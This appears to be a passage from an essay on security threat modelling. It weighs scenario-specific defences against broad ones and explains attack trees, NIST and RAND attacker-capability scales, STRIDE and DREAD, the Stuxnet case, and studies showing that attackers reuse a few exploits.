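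Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may find things out for himself. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender hasn't prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the death toll of either to 200,000.

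If the attacker knows only what the defender knows, he chooses B, and the defender should prepare heavily for B. That saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), against 480,000 for preparing lightly for both. But suppose the attacker can discover beforehand whether B will work. He uses B if it will, which has a 60 percent chance, and otherwise tries A. Preparing heavily for B still saves 540,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both now saves

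0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender has the same information in both cases, but the better choice depends on what the attacker can learn. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst result across the possibilities is least bad.

Past data can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox invent a record of attacks in which the defender sees only the first row of this table:

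| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is easier than A for both groups of attackers. A looks like the weak point only because elite attackers nearly always chose it, which raised its overall success rate. If the defender blocks A and everyone moves to B with the same success rates as before, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29 percent to about 49 percent.

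Brown and Cox were answering an article by Ezell and colleagues (2010), which argued that estimating an attack's probability from current knowledge is not fundamentally different from doing so for a natural hazard. They also addressed the possible objection that good experts will allow for what terrorists know, replying that doing so may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts don't.

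The calculation does have to account for the defender's choice. But a model of an attacker who sees everything and always picks the best option is also a guess, because real attackers have limited money and skill and sometimes choose badly. An analyst can leave fewer choices to guess about by ruling out attacks that the attacker couldn't carry out, as RAND did in a 2009 screening procedure. Any opponent that observes defences and reacts to them, whether a terrorist or possibly an AI system, can make a fixed probability out of date.

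### Ten targets and one budget

Instead of using a fixed probability of attack, analysts can model a game in which each side's choice depends on the other's. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) built such models in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* for cases including the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the Border Patrol at Yuma, Arizona. The defender acts first, and an intelligent attacker sees the defence and responds. The defender looks for the choice that leaves him best off after that response.

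A small example can test Schneier's argument. Suppose a country has ten targets, each worth 100, and expects one attack, which destroys its target unless something stops it. The budget can either protect one target completely or pay for investigators who stop 30 percent of plots, whatever the target. The investigators are a scenario-independent defence, one that helps whatever the attacker does.

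If the attacker chooses blindly, he has a one-in-ten chance of picking the protected target, so the expected loss is 90. If he can see the defences, he avoids that target and the loss rises to 100, the same as if the country had spent nothing. Investigation leaves an expected loss of 70 in both cases.

The comparison is slightly unfair to guards, because a sensible defender wouldn't put them all in one place. If a tenth of the protection stops a tenth of the attacks, he can spread the money evenly over the ten targets:

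| | Protect one target | Protect all ten lightly | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind attacker | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Attacker who observes defences | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Spreading the guards works better against an observant attacker because it leaves him no easy target. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves a general version of this for a defender who must move first. In equilibrium, the defender arranges his resources to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the targets differently.

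The 30 percent in the example is an invented figure, and real governments don't know theirs. But Schneier's conclusion doesn't require investigators to be very good. With ten equal targets, as in the example, investigation beats the best use of guards if it stops more than one plot in ten, and with a hundred targets the threshold falls to one in a hundred.

The answer changes when the targets are unequal. If one of the ten is worth 1,000 and everything else stays the same, an observant attacker will go for that target if he can. Investigation stops him 30 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 700. The defender does much better by protecting the big target instead, because the attack then moves to an ordinary one and the loss is only 100.

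This holds even if the target is worth much less than ten times as much as the others. Against an observant attacker, protecting it is the better choice once it is worth more than about 143, because 70 percent of 143 is 100. This threshold assumes that protection works perfectly and that guarding a valuable target costs no more than guarding an ordinary one.

Now suppose there are two targets worth 1,000, and the budget can still protect only one. The attacker hits the other, and the loss is 1,000. Investigation is again the better choice, with a loss of 700. A paper that Schneier (2008) recommended similarly argues that protection makes sense only when a defender can protect a whole class of targets and losing one of them would have very large consequences.

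Schneier's critique therefore depends on there being many comparable targets. Where one target stands out, a country should usually protect it first and spend the rest on investigation. In the example, once the big target is safe, spending a second budget of the same size on investigators reduces the loss from 100 to 70. Spending it on guards for an ordinary target would leave the loss at 100.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out the best allocation of defensive resources in a more general setting. He starts with sites where guarding one doesn't protect the others, then adds spending on borders, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protects every site if it succeeds. He also considers a defender who isn't sure which targets the terrorists prefer, and threats that come partly from nature, such as disease. The last case favours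 public health spending, because a hospital ward that can treat victims of a biological attack can also treat people in an ordinary epidemic.

Visible defences can also give attackers information. In Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), the defender knows which of his sites are weak and the attacker does not. Spending more on a weak site makes it safer, but the attacker may learn from the spending that the site is weak. For example, a new fence around an obscure chemical plant could be an attacker's first sign that the plant is worth attacking.

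### What blocking a scenario can still achieve

In the ten-target example, the attacker loses nothing by changing targets. A real attacker probably starts with the plan that suits him best, so losing it leaves him with one that is harder, less certain or less damaging. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes defensive measures as attempts either to raise the cost of an attack or to reduce its chance of success. If each attack costs more, a group with a fixed budget can afford fewer of them.

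Suppose raiding a bank vault costs a group 10 units of money, raiding an armoured van costs 15, and the group values the two targets equally. Securing the vault moves the group to the van but cuts the number of raids it can afford by a third. If raiding the van had also cost 10, securing the vault would have achieved nothing. So the value of blocking the easiest attack depends on how much worse the next one is for the attacker. Schneier's argument is strongest against measures like a ban on one type of blade, because another weapon is nearly as easy to get.

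Enders drew a broader conclusion from his own research, telling Bocchino that "defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism" and that governments do better by going after terrorists' weapons, money and recruits. This fits Schneier's advice well, because a group without money can't pay for any kind of attack. But offensive measures don't always work either. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy, including two 1984 laws and a 1986 raid on Libya, had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. Freezing a bank account and bombing a country are very different measures, so we can't infer much about one from evidence that the other works.

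Scenario-independent defences also have limits. Investigation works best when a plot involves several people who have to meet, talk and buy things, and a person acting alone leaves less to find. Terrorists can adapt to investigators by hiding or reorganising in the ways that Jackson and colleagues list. If they do, the 30 percent in the example falls over time, but it falls for every target at once and leaves no obvious gap for the attacker to use. Emergency response can save many lives after a bomb in a shopping mall, but almost none after a bomb in an airliner at high altitude.

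Brown and Cox put more weight on resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly. They argue that what matters for a power grid is whether a terrorist attack on a substation could black out a region, as an accident did in the north-eastern United States in 2003, rather than whether the attack happens. Engineers can study the effects of a substation failure without knowing its cause. Extra capacity in the right place helps against terrorists, storms and human error.

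### Scenarios as stress tests

A planner can also use a detailed scenario without expecting it to happen. Richard Clarke's Learjet exercise in 1998 exposed a gap in the Pentagon's procedures that mattered for any attack by air. If officials had responded by tightening security around Learjets, that would have been a movie-plot defence.

American military planners are having the same argument about Taiwan, on a much larger scale. *Beyond The Taiwan Scenario* (Lee, 2025), by a RAND political scientist, describes how US defence planning has concentrated on one case, a large Chinese amphibious invasion of the island. Supporters regard this as a stress test, arguing that if the armed forces can win the hardest war, they can probably handle anything easier.

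Lee thinks it is sensible to prepare for the invasion because of how dangerous it could be and how soon it could come. Taiwan may be like the target worth 1,000 in the ten-target example. But she objects to letting one scenario dominate. The Taiwan scenario is a short, decisive war at sea and in the air, and a force designed to win it may be badly prepared for a long war, attacks on American ports, or fighting outside the western Pacific. Those conflicts require different things, such as a large industrial base and supply lines that keep working under attack, so they are not easier versions of the same war.

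Lee also sees a strategic drawback to concentrating on one scenario. Doing so can deter an opponent and reassure allies, but it also lets the opponent concentrate on that scenario, when he might otherwise have had to prepare for several. This is close to Schneier's complaint, but Lee draws a milder conclusion. She would keep the scenario and add others, including unlikely ones. A RAND study she co-wrote describes nine possible long wars with China, in settings from the Indian Ocean to the space between the Earth and the Moon.

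Lee also recommends capabilities-based planning, in which planners first ask what abilities would help against a wide range of threats and only then consider particular enemies and places. This method still requires judgment, and she warns that the armed services may bend any method to suit their own interests. But it pushes planners to ask whether a purchase would still be useful if they were wrong about the war.

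Asking whether the resulting changes would help in other scenarios is a better way to tell a stress test from a movie-plot defence than asking whether the story is realistic. An exercise about a bomb at a particular stadium is worthwhile if it shows that the city's hospitals can't handle 500 injured people in an evening, and the city then increases their capacity. If the city only buys a new gate for the stadium, it has prepared for just one of the ways those people could be hurt.

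### Blame in hindsight

Schneier's fourth premise, that voters reward visible defences, helps explain why officials keep choosing gates when investigation is so often a better use of money. He thought in 2005 that voting for missile defence made for better campaigning than voting for more intelligence funding. The people in charge of security also expect blame in hindsight, and "Defending particular targets protects reputations and careers," as Schneier put it.

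The example of ten equal targets shows why this can be rational for the official. If the attacker can see the defences and picks at random among the unprotected targets, each target starts with a 10 percent chance of being attacked. If one manager spends the whole budget on gates for his own target, his risk falls to zero and the risk to each of the others rises to about 11 percent, so the country's expected loss is still 100. If the same money goes to investigators, the country's expected loss falls to 70, but the manager still faces a 7 percent chance of an attack on his target, so he will prefer the gates if he would lose his job over such an attack.

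Funding rules can encourage the same behaviour. Brown and Cox objected that the Department of Homeland Security required grant applicants to submit tables of threats and their consequences, which have nothing to do with resilience. They also argued that government support for terrorism insurance protects private owners from losses and so gives them less reason to make their systems robust.

Schneier supports the premise with examples, not measurements, so it is hard to say how much spending on specific defences comes from fear of blame and how much from honest mistakes about risk. After an attack, officials should have to explain why they left the target unprotected if it was worth far more than the others or if warnings had pointed to it. But when there are thousands of similar targets, any sensible budget leaves nearly all of them unprotected, and the one terrorists choose will look neglected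 afterwards however well the government spent its money.

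## How threat modelers judge an attack by the attacker's capability and cost

Blocking an attack is worth more when the attacker's next-best option is much harder, so a defender needs a way to compare those options. Schneier described one for computer security in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). The defender lists the ways an attacker could reach a single goal, estimates what each would require, and crosses out the ones that the assumed attacker can't manage, regardless of how strange any of them sounds.

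### Building an attack tree

The attacker's goal goes at the top of the tree, with the ways of achieving it underneath. The defender splits each of those into smaller steps until he reaches leaves, which are actions simple enough to price. The attacker needs only one of the branches under an OR but all of the branches under an AND.

The tree below takes its branches from Schneier's example of a safe, and their names also appear in Kuipers's *Analysis of Attack Trees*. The costs of bribing and threatening the owner are Schneier's, and the other figures are illustrative.

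- **Open the safe (OR)**
  - Pick the lock: $35,000
  - Cut it open: $15,000
  - Install it badly, so that it is easy to open later: $120,000
  - **Learn the combination (OR)**
    - Find it written down: $90,000
    - **Get it from the owner (OR)**
      - Threaten him: $60,000
      - Blackmail him: $110,000
      - Bribe him: $20,000
      - **Eavesdrop (AND)**
        - Listen to a conversation: $25,000
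        - Get him to say the combination during it: $45,000

The defender then adds up the costs from the bottom of the tree to the top. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to pay for every step, while an OR node costs only as much as its cheapest branch.

1. Eavesdropping costs 25,000 + 45,000 = $70,000.
2. Getting the combination from the owner costs the lowest of 60,000, 110,000, 20,000 and 70,000, which is $20,000.
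3. Learning the combination costs the lower of 90,000 and 20,000, again $20,000.
4. Opening the safe costs the lowest of 35,000, 15,000, 120,000 and 20,000, which is $15,000.

Suppose the thief has $50,000. The only attacks he can afford are picking the lock, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Eavesdropping requires two steps, and he can pay for either one but not both.

Schneier also removes attacks costing more than $100,000 from his own attack tree, but for a different reason: the contents of the safe may be worth only that much. A thief can't spend more than he has and won't spend more than he stands to gain. The second limit is harder to apply to attackers who don't want money. Schneier notes that organised criminals will risk prison and terrorists may be willing to die, while bored graduate students testing a system usually won't resort to blackmail.

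Leaves can carry information besides cost, such as whether an attack needs special equipment. A thief with no tools can't pick the lock or cut the safe, so his cheapest attack is the $20,000 bribe. Schneier considers raising the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The thief's cheapest attack would then be to threaten that person, at $60,000. The tree lets the owner foresee this displacement. The pay rise adds $40,000 to the thief's costs instead of $60,000, and the owner now has to worry about violence. It makes no difference to a thief who owns a cutting torch, whose cheapest attack still costs $15,000.

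Attack trees can also show that people are worrying about the wrong attack. Users of PGP, a program for encrypting email, used to argue about whether their keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long. Schneier compared relying on the longer key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it. His tree for PGP showed that the choice hardly mattered, because recording what the victim types is much easier than breaking either key.

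Anyone who draws an attack tree will probably forget some attacks, so Schneier recommends passing it to other people, possibly over several months. Adding a forgotten attack to the safe tree could make the safe look weaker but never stronger, because an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch. Forgetting a necessary step, a common fault in movie plots, makes an attack look too cheap. So if the steps and prices are right, the cheapest attack costs at most $15,000, but the tree can't prove that the safe is strong because a cheaper attack could be missing from it.

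### Describing the attacker

The cost of an attack depends on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, says the costs in its example assume an attacker who hires other people. A skilled intruder might spend almost nothing and lack only time. The extract advises modelling as many kinds of attacker as seem realistic.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more formal way of describing them. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates an attacker on three scales, each with five levels from very low to very high. These are the two ends and the middle:

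| | Very low | Moderate | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Enough of each for several successful attacks | Very sophisticated and well funded, able to create opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks |
| Intent | Wants to disrupt or deface, and doesn't care about detection | Wants particular sensitive information or a foothold, and tries to avoid detection | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function, and hides only as far as that helps |
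| Targeting | May have no particular target | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable organisations | Uses reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue one organisation, down to its staff and suppliers |

Intent covers both what the attacker wants and what he wants to avoid. Cyber Prep, a similar scheme from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, explicitly includes both.

NIST gives three reasons to expect that an attacker won't start an attack: it needs more capability than he has, he doesn't think it will get him what he wants, or he isn't targeting the organisation. NIST applies the first reason only if the attacker knows he lacks the capability, which is sensible because overconfident people do try things that are beyond them and can hurt others even when they fail.

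NIST's method also lets an organisation drop an attack from its assessment if it has identified no adversary able to carry it out, which excludes most movie-plot threats. But the organisation may have missed a capable adversary, especially if it didn't search thoroughly.

The scores look more precise than they are. NIST lets an organisation score the likelihood that an attack will start and the likelihood that it will do harm, then combine the two by taking the higher score, the lower score or a weighted average, among other rules. If the two scores are 2 and 8 out of 10, the combined score could be 8, 2 or 5. If they were instead probabilities, 0.2 that an attack starts and 0.8 that an attack does harm once started, the chance of a harmful attack would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. NIST requires organisations to state which rule they used, so readers can see how the score was calculated.

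RAND has a scale with actual budgets. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, studied how to stop people stealing the learned parameters of advanced AI models. They defined five levels of operational capacity, which describe the resources behind a single operation:

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
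| 2. Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100, in several professions | One year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
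| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access developed over decades |

RAND revised the report in June 2024, mainly to add acknowledgments and correct formatting. A follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the five levels unchanged and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

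The levels classify operations, so the same government can appear at more than one level. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but it reserves level 5 for a handful of those states' highest-priority operations. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher may have far less money and skill than a criminal gang but already has access to what he wants to steal. RAND put the two at the same level because defending against them takes a similar amount of investment.

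Money alone is a poor guide to an attacker's capability. The terrorists in Schneier's first contest had the money and numbers for level 3 but none of the skills.

RAND's experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation at each level of attacker capability would be to succeed against an average technology company using each of 38 attack methods. According to the report, eight of the methods were probably out of reach for the bottom three levels but feasible for at least one of the top two. A company that worries only about criminals doesn't need to defend against those eight.

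The experts consulted for the 2026 report also found several methods that worked at every level, including exploiting exposed passwords and badly configured systems, and tricking employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these succeed mainly because of defenders' mistakes. Weak attackers can still be a threat because there may be many of them. If an amateur has a 1 percent chance of getting in and 200 amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent.

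### Two questions about a new threat

Trees and profiles take work to build, and a security planner may hear about more new plots than he has time to analyse. In *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) proposed sorting the plots with two questions.

1. Is this a niche threat, one that existing security efforts can deal with?
2. If it isn't, how easily could an attacker carry it out?

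If a new threat is a lesser case of something planners already prepare for, they handle it as part of that work. They consider it separately if it is too unusual, too likely or too harmful to treat that way, or if it reveals a significant new weakness. Planners then rank these remaining threats by how easy they are to carry out. Jackson and Frelinger wanted planners to be able to learn from new threats without changing direction for each one.

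Schneier posted their abstract on his blog under the title "Research on Movie-Plot Threats", adding only that it could be interesting. It suits his critique because the first question is whether a plot needs a new defence.

The second question requires comparing the attack with the attacker's other options. RAND had made this point a year earlier in a study of terrorists using drones and cruise missiles. In a summary reposted in DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), RAND argues that planners can't assess such a threat in isolation because adversaries always have many options. A drone attack may be feasible but still a poor choice for someone who could do the same damage with a van.

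Ranking by ease, however, puts a difficult attack that would kill thousands below an easy one that would kill two. Consequences are part of the first question, but a planner should probably consider them again when ranking the remaining threats.

### One plot, three methods

Suppose six people want to stop a city's underground trains for a day to embarrass the government. They have $100,000 between them and know nothing about railway signalling. In their plan, three of them hide inside vending machines that the control centre has ordered. At night they climb out, overpower the staff and take over the signalling computers.

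An attack tree puts this plan beside the alternatives, again with illustrative costs:

- **Stop the trains for a day (OR)**
  - **Vending machine plot (AND): $220,000**
    - Buy and convert the machines: $30,000
    - Bribe someone at the delivery firm: $40,000
    - Hire someone who can operate the signalling: $150,000
  - Bribe a controller to shut the system down: $60,000
  - Damage unguarded equipment beside the track: $5,000

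The group can't afford the vending machines, so the defender crosses out that branch. The cheapest attack is to damage trackside equipment, which is too mundane for a movie plot.

The group's profile gives a second reason for doubt. On NIST's scales, the group rates high on intent, because it wants to disrupt the railway's main function, and high on targeting, because it has studied one organisation's deliveries. But it rates low on capability, because the plan needs someone who understands signalling and the group would have to trust an outsider with the whole plot to get one. If its members realise this, NIST would not expect them to try.

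For the two RAND questions, the vending machines matter only as a way into the building. A control centre that already inspects large deliveries and can run a reduced service when the signalling fails has most of the protection it needs. If nobody inspects deliveries, the plot has revealed a real gap, and closing it would also help against ordinary thieves. Even if the planner decides that the threat is new, the attack is still much harder to carry out than the trackside damage.

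All three methods count against buying a defence designed for vending machines, but they depend on different facts. If the attacker had $10 million and trained engineers, neither his budget nor his skills would rule the plot out. It would still cost him 44 times as much as damaging the track, so he would need a special reason to choose it, such as wanting secret access for later. The answer to the first RAND question wouldn't change, because inspecting deliveries helps against both rich and poor intruders. That question is therefore the most useful of the three methods when the defender isn't sure who the attacker is.

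### STRIDE and DREAD

Software companies often start from the system instead of the attacker. Microsoft developed STRIDE in 1999 as a list of six kinds of threat, each of which damages a property that a secure system should have. Applied to the signalling computers, it looks like this:

| Kind of threat | Property at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An intruder logs in as a controller |
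| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes a signal setting |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A controller denies making a change, and no record proves otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the staff's passwords |
| Denial of service | Availability | Controllers can't use the system |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A maintenance worker's account gains a controller's powers |

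Engineers draw a diagram of the system and how data moves through it, then check each part against STRIDE's list of six threat types. Only some of the six apply to each type of part, which shortens the job (Microsoft, *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*). Microsoft had previously asked people to brainstorm, but found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure (*STRIDE chart*, 2007). With a checklist, engineers consider dull threats as well as exciting ones. It also suits people with no security background, the users described in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008).

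STRIDE does not measure how plausible a threat is. In the procedure described in Microsoft's *Threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), the engineer asks whether a threat applies to a part of the system. If it does, the team must do something about it, whether the likely attacker is a teenager or a foreign intelligence agency.

This is less wasteful than it sounds, because a software fix often works against many attackers at once. Encrypting a password file protects it however the thief reached it, so STRIDE tends to produce the broad defence that Schneier wanted. But a team can't always afford every fix. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* allows a team to accept a threat that is real but unlikely or minor, which requires someone to estimate how likely it is.

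Microsoft tried to make this estimate with DREAD, which it added in 2002, according to a talk by Shostack (2008). The name stands for damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) describes it as a way to rank threats that complements STRIDE. Teams typically scored a threat out of ten on each of the five criteria and averaged the scores.

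Microsoft had given up DREAD by 2008 because the scores were subjective and people rating the same threat disagreed. If one engineer gives a flaw 2 for discoverability and another gives it 9, the average of DREAD's five ratings changes by 1.4 points. That is enough to reorder a list of threats, and neither engineer has an obvious way to prove the other wrong.

Even when everyone agrees on the scores, DREAD's average doesn't show which attackers could or would carry out an attack. A flaw that would ruin every customer but is very hard to use might score 10, 2, 2, 10 and 1, while a minor nuisance that anyone can cause might score 2, 8, 8, 2 and 5. Both average 5, although a criminal gang would probably only manage the second and a hostile state might want the first.

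### Mossad or not-Mossad

James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, thought that his profession spent too much time on extraordinary attackers. His humorous magazine column *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014) compared the threat models in security papers to soap-opera scripts, full of villains with fantastic but oddly limited powers. He offered a simpler scheme: "Basically, you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad."

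Mickens argues that people will probably be fine if they choose a good password and ignore suspicious emails, unless their enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. He jokes that Mossad's targets are going to die, and suggests they try defences such as magical amulets, or faking their own deaths and moving into a submarine.

A defence has value only against attackers it might stop. Ordinary people need protection from former partners and spammers, and Mickens wanted researchers to make good passwords easier to create instead of studying how someone might hijack a pacemaker with a garage door opener. Gallagher, Barradas and Santos (2023) make a similar argument about anonymous communication systems, which researchers usually test against an adversary who can watch or interfere with traffic everywhere. Gallagher and colleagues think that considering only such adversaries may lead designers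 to miss good compromises between security and usefulness.

Two categories are too few, however. Three of RAND's five levels lie between the amateur and the top-priority state operation, and a company facing ten professional criminals with $1 million needs much more than good passwords. Mossad also has to choose its targets, and most people are safe because it has no interest in them, though a journalist or a nuclear engineer can't rely on that. NIST's scales treat an attacker's interest in a victim as a matter of intent and targeting.

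*Rationalizing threat models*, a blog post, warns against using Mossad as an excuse to leave a danger out of a threat model, on the grounds that anyone powerful enough to cause it could already do whatever they liked. Admitting that the defender doesn't yet know how to stop the danger is more helpful, because the danger then stays on the list and somebody may eventually find a defence.

### How well defenders can guess

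Every method except STRIDE depends on estimates of what attackers can do. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modeling at Microsoft, doubts that most people can make these estimates. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he argues that most people don't know what matters to an attacker or how an attacker approaches a problem. He compares telling people to think like an attacker to telling them to think like a professional chef. In 2006, a Microsoft developer bluntly told him to give useful advice instead.

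Shostack prefers to start from what people are building. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, he asks whether defenders should really begin by reading books about what motivates the Chinese or Israeli army. He still thinks they should pay attention to what real attackers do, and records of past attacks are a better source for this than imagination.

His objection applies more to the prices on an attack tree than to its structure. An engineer can usually see that a safe has a lock and an owner without knowing anything about burglars, but has little idea what a bribe would cost. Someone who uses a tree should therefore check how wrong a price would have to be to change the decision. With a budget of $50,000, the thief couldn't afford the $60,000 threat, but he could if the true cost were $45,000.

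The vending machine plot would have cost only a little more than twice the group's budget, which is a weak reason to dismiss it. The gap between $220,000 and $5,000 is a much better reason, because either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the first would still be larger. RAND's levels also allow for large errors, since each budget is ten or a hundred times the one below.

Guesses seem to be least reliable for the most powerful attackers. The experts in the 2024 RAND study agreed much more about what attackers at levels 1 to 3 could do than about those at levels 4 and 5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spies, break-ins and tampering with suppliers, the methods film plots tend to use.

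Schneier warned in 1999 that the values on an attack tree change as attacks become easier, so even a good estimate goes out of date. RAND gives the example of a $180 USB cable that can provide full remote control of a device and is within the budget of a level 1 amateur. This is a commodified attack, one that uses ready-made tools many attackers can buy or copy. The buyer doesn't need the skill it took to design the cable.

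Suppose an attack costs $1 million today and its price halves every two years. An attacker with $10,000 will be able to afford it in about 13 years. If somebody sells a kit, that could happen in a week. A defender who rules out a branch of an attack tree because it is too expensive for the attacker should record the date and reassess it later.

### Stuxnet

Some attackers can afford attacks that look absurd. In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage the uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It could travel on USB sticks and so reach computers with no internet connection, and it used four previously unknown flaws in Windows. Once it found the right industrial controllers, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. It is thought to have damaged about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute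 it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially admitted it.

A planner who had described this attack in 2008 might well have been told that it sounded like a film. An attack tree would show the plot as many steps joined by AND, meaning that all of them had to succeed. The attackers had to learn how the plant was set up, write code that recognised its controllers, get the code inside, and hide the damage from the people monitoring the plant. The budget is still secret, but almost any criminal gang would have found the attack far too expensive and had no way to profit from it.

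For a state that wanted to delay Iran's nuclear programme, the alternatives to a secret worm were worse. The obvious one, an air strike, would have risked a war. Attack cost includes the risk of being caught and what happens afterwards, so the worm may have had the lower attack cost.

Attacker profiles handle this case well if the defender assesses his enemies honestly. Iran knew that very capable adversaries wanted to stop its main nuclear work and were studying that particular plant, which puts them at or near the top of all three NIST scales. On RAND's scale, the operation belongs at level 4 or 5. Assuming an ordinary hacker would have been a mistake. But a correct profile doesn't guarantee a successful defence, since RAND lists the Iranian nuclear programme among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

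The two-question screen does less well with Stuxnet. Controls on USB sticks might have covered the way in, but the false readings were unusual enough to need separate thought, and perhaps an independent set of instruments. Under the second question, Stuxnet would then have ranked near the bottom of the list because it was so hard to carry out. Jackson and Frelinger were writing about terrorists, for whom difficulty is a reasonable guide, but it is a bad guide when one target is exceptionally valuable and the enemy has the resources to carry out difficult attacks.

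Only some organizations had reason to prepare for an attack like Stuxnet. Iran had very few enrichment plants and a short list of powerful enemies, so it would have been sensible to study an elaborate attack on Natanz. A bakery with the same model of controller had no such reason. Stuxnet still had some effect on the bakery's risk, because the worm spread to computers far outside Iran and other malware writers soon copied one of its methods for infecting Windows. They got that method for almost nothing, though a government had probably paid a great deal to develop it.

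## Which attacks are carried out, and why most options go unused

An attack tree shows which attacks an attacker could afford, but he may never try most of them. Computer security is a good place to check this, because security companies record millions of attacks and can often tell which software flaw each one used. Their records show that attackers use a small fraction of the flaws available to them and keep using the same ones for years.

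### A few flaws, used repeatedly

Many threat models assume that an attacker might use any weakness they can find. Allodi and Etalle (2017), in *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling*, see this assumption in NIST's risk guidance, in maps of every route an attacker could take through a network, and in game-theory models where the attacker knows all the defender's weak points. A defender who accepts this assumption has thousands of flaws to fix, because an attacker needs only one of them.

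The evidence suggests that attackers rely on a small number of exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a vulnerability. Criminals can buy kits of ready-made exploits. These kits were behind millions of attacks, but each held ten exploits at most, and later kits held only three or four. Attackers typically kept an exploit in use for almost two years before replacing it on a large scale. Zero-days, flaws that attackers discover before the software's maker can fix them, followed the same pattern. A search of historical attack records from around the world found fewer than twenty. Two of them accounted for two million attacks, and the attack volume for the rest was about 100,000 times lower.

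In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) estimate that about 100 of 50,000 vulnerabilities, or 0.2 percent, account for the real risk from attacks on the web. They suggest this is because writing a new exploit takes a lot of work up front, while keeping an old one working takes little. Software can disguise an old exploit from antivirus programs in minutes, and computer owners are slow to install fixes. An attacker who dislikes unnecessary work will therefore keep using his old exploit until it is no longer profitable.

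If that is right, attackers should rarely write a second exploit for the same version of a program, since it would reach no new victims. Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attack signatures that the security firm Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers. They found few second exploits for the same version of a browser plug-in, but the results for server software were unclear. When two attacks on similar computers came 1,000 days apart, both still used the same exploit in about 20 percent of cases.

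Internet Explorer 7 was an exception, because attackers used two different flaws in it. But the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other, with new variable names, so the extra exploit took almost no work. The exception fits the explanation, and it suggests that attackers might exploit more flaws if every exploit took so little work.

The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers each pair of attacks hit. Allodi and colleagues also accept that the reason may be a shortage of people who can write good exploits, rather than laziness. A defender can use the pattern without knowing which explanation is correct, but would need to know to predict how long it will last.

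### More recent counts

Symantec's data date from 2013 or earlier, and newer studies find that attackers use a larger share of known flaws. *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and the security association FIRST, found evidence that about 6 percent of all published vulnerabilities had been exploited. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits* puts the number at 13,807. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, April 2026) gives a similar figure of 5 to 7 percent.

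The 0.2 and 6 percent figures differ partly because they are defined differently. The lower figure covers the flaws that matter in mass attacks on the web, while the higher one includes any flaw that somebody has exploited at least once. Attackers make little use of most of those. In the Cyentia study, fewer than 5 percent of exploited flaws affected more than a tenth of organisations. Attackers also kept using old flaws, and 38 percent of exploitation attempts targeted ones published over ten years earlier.

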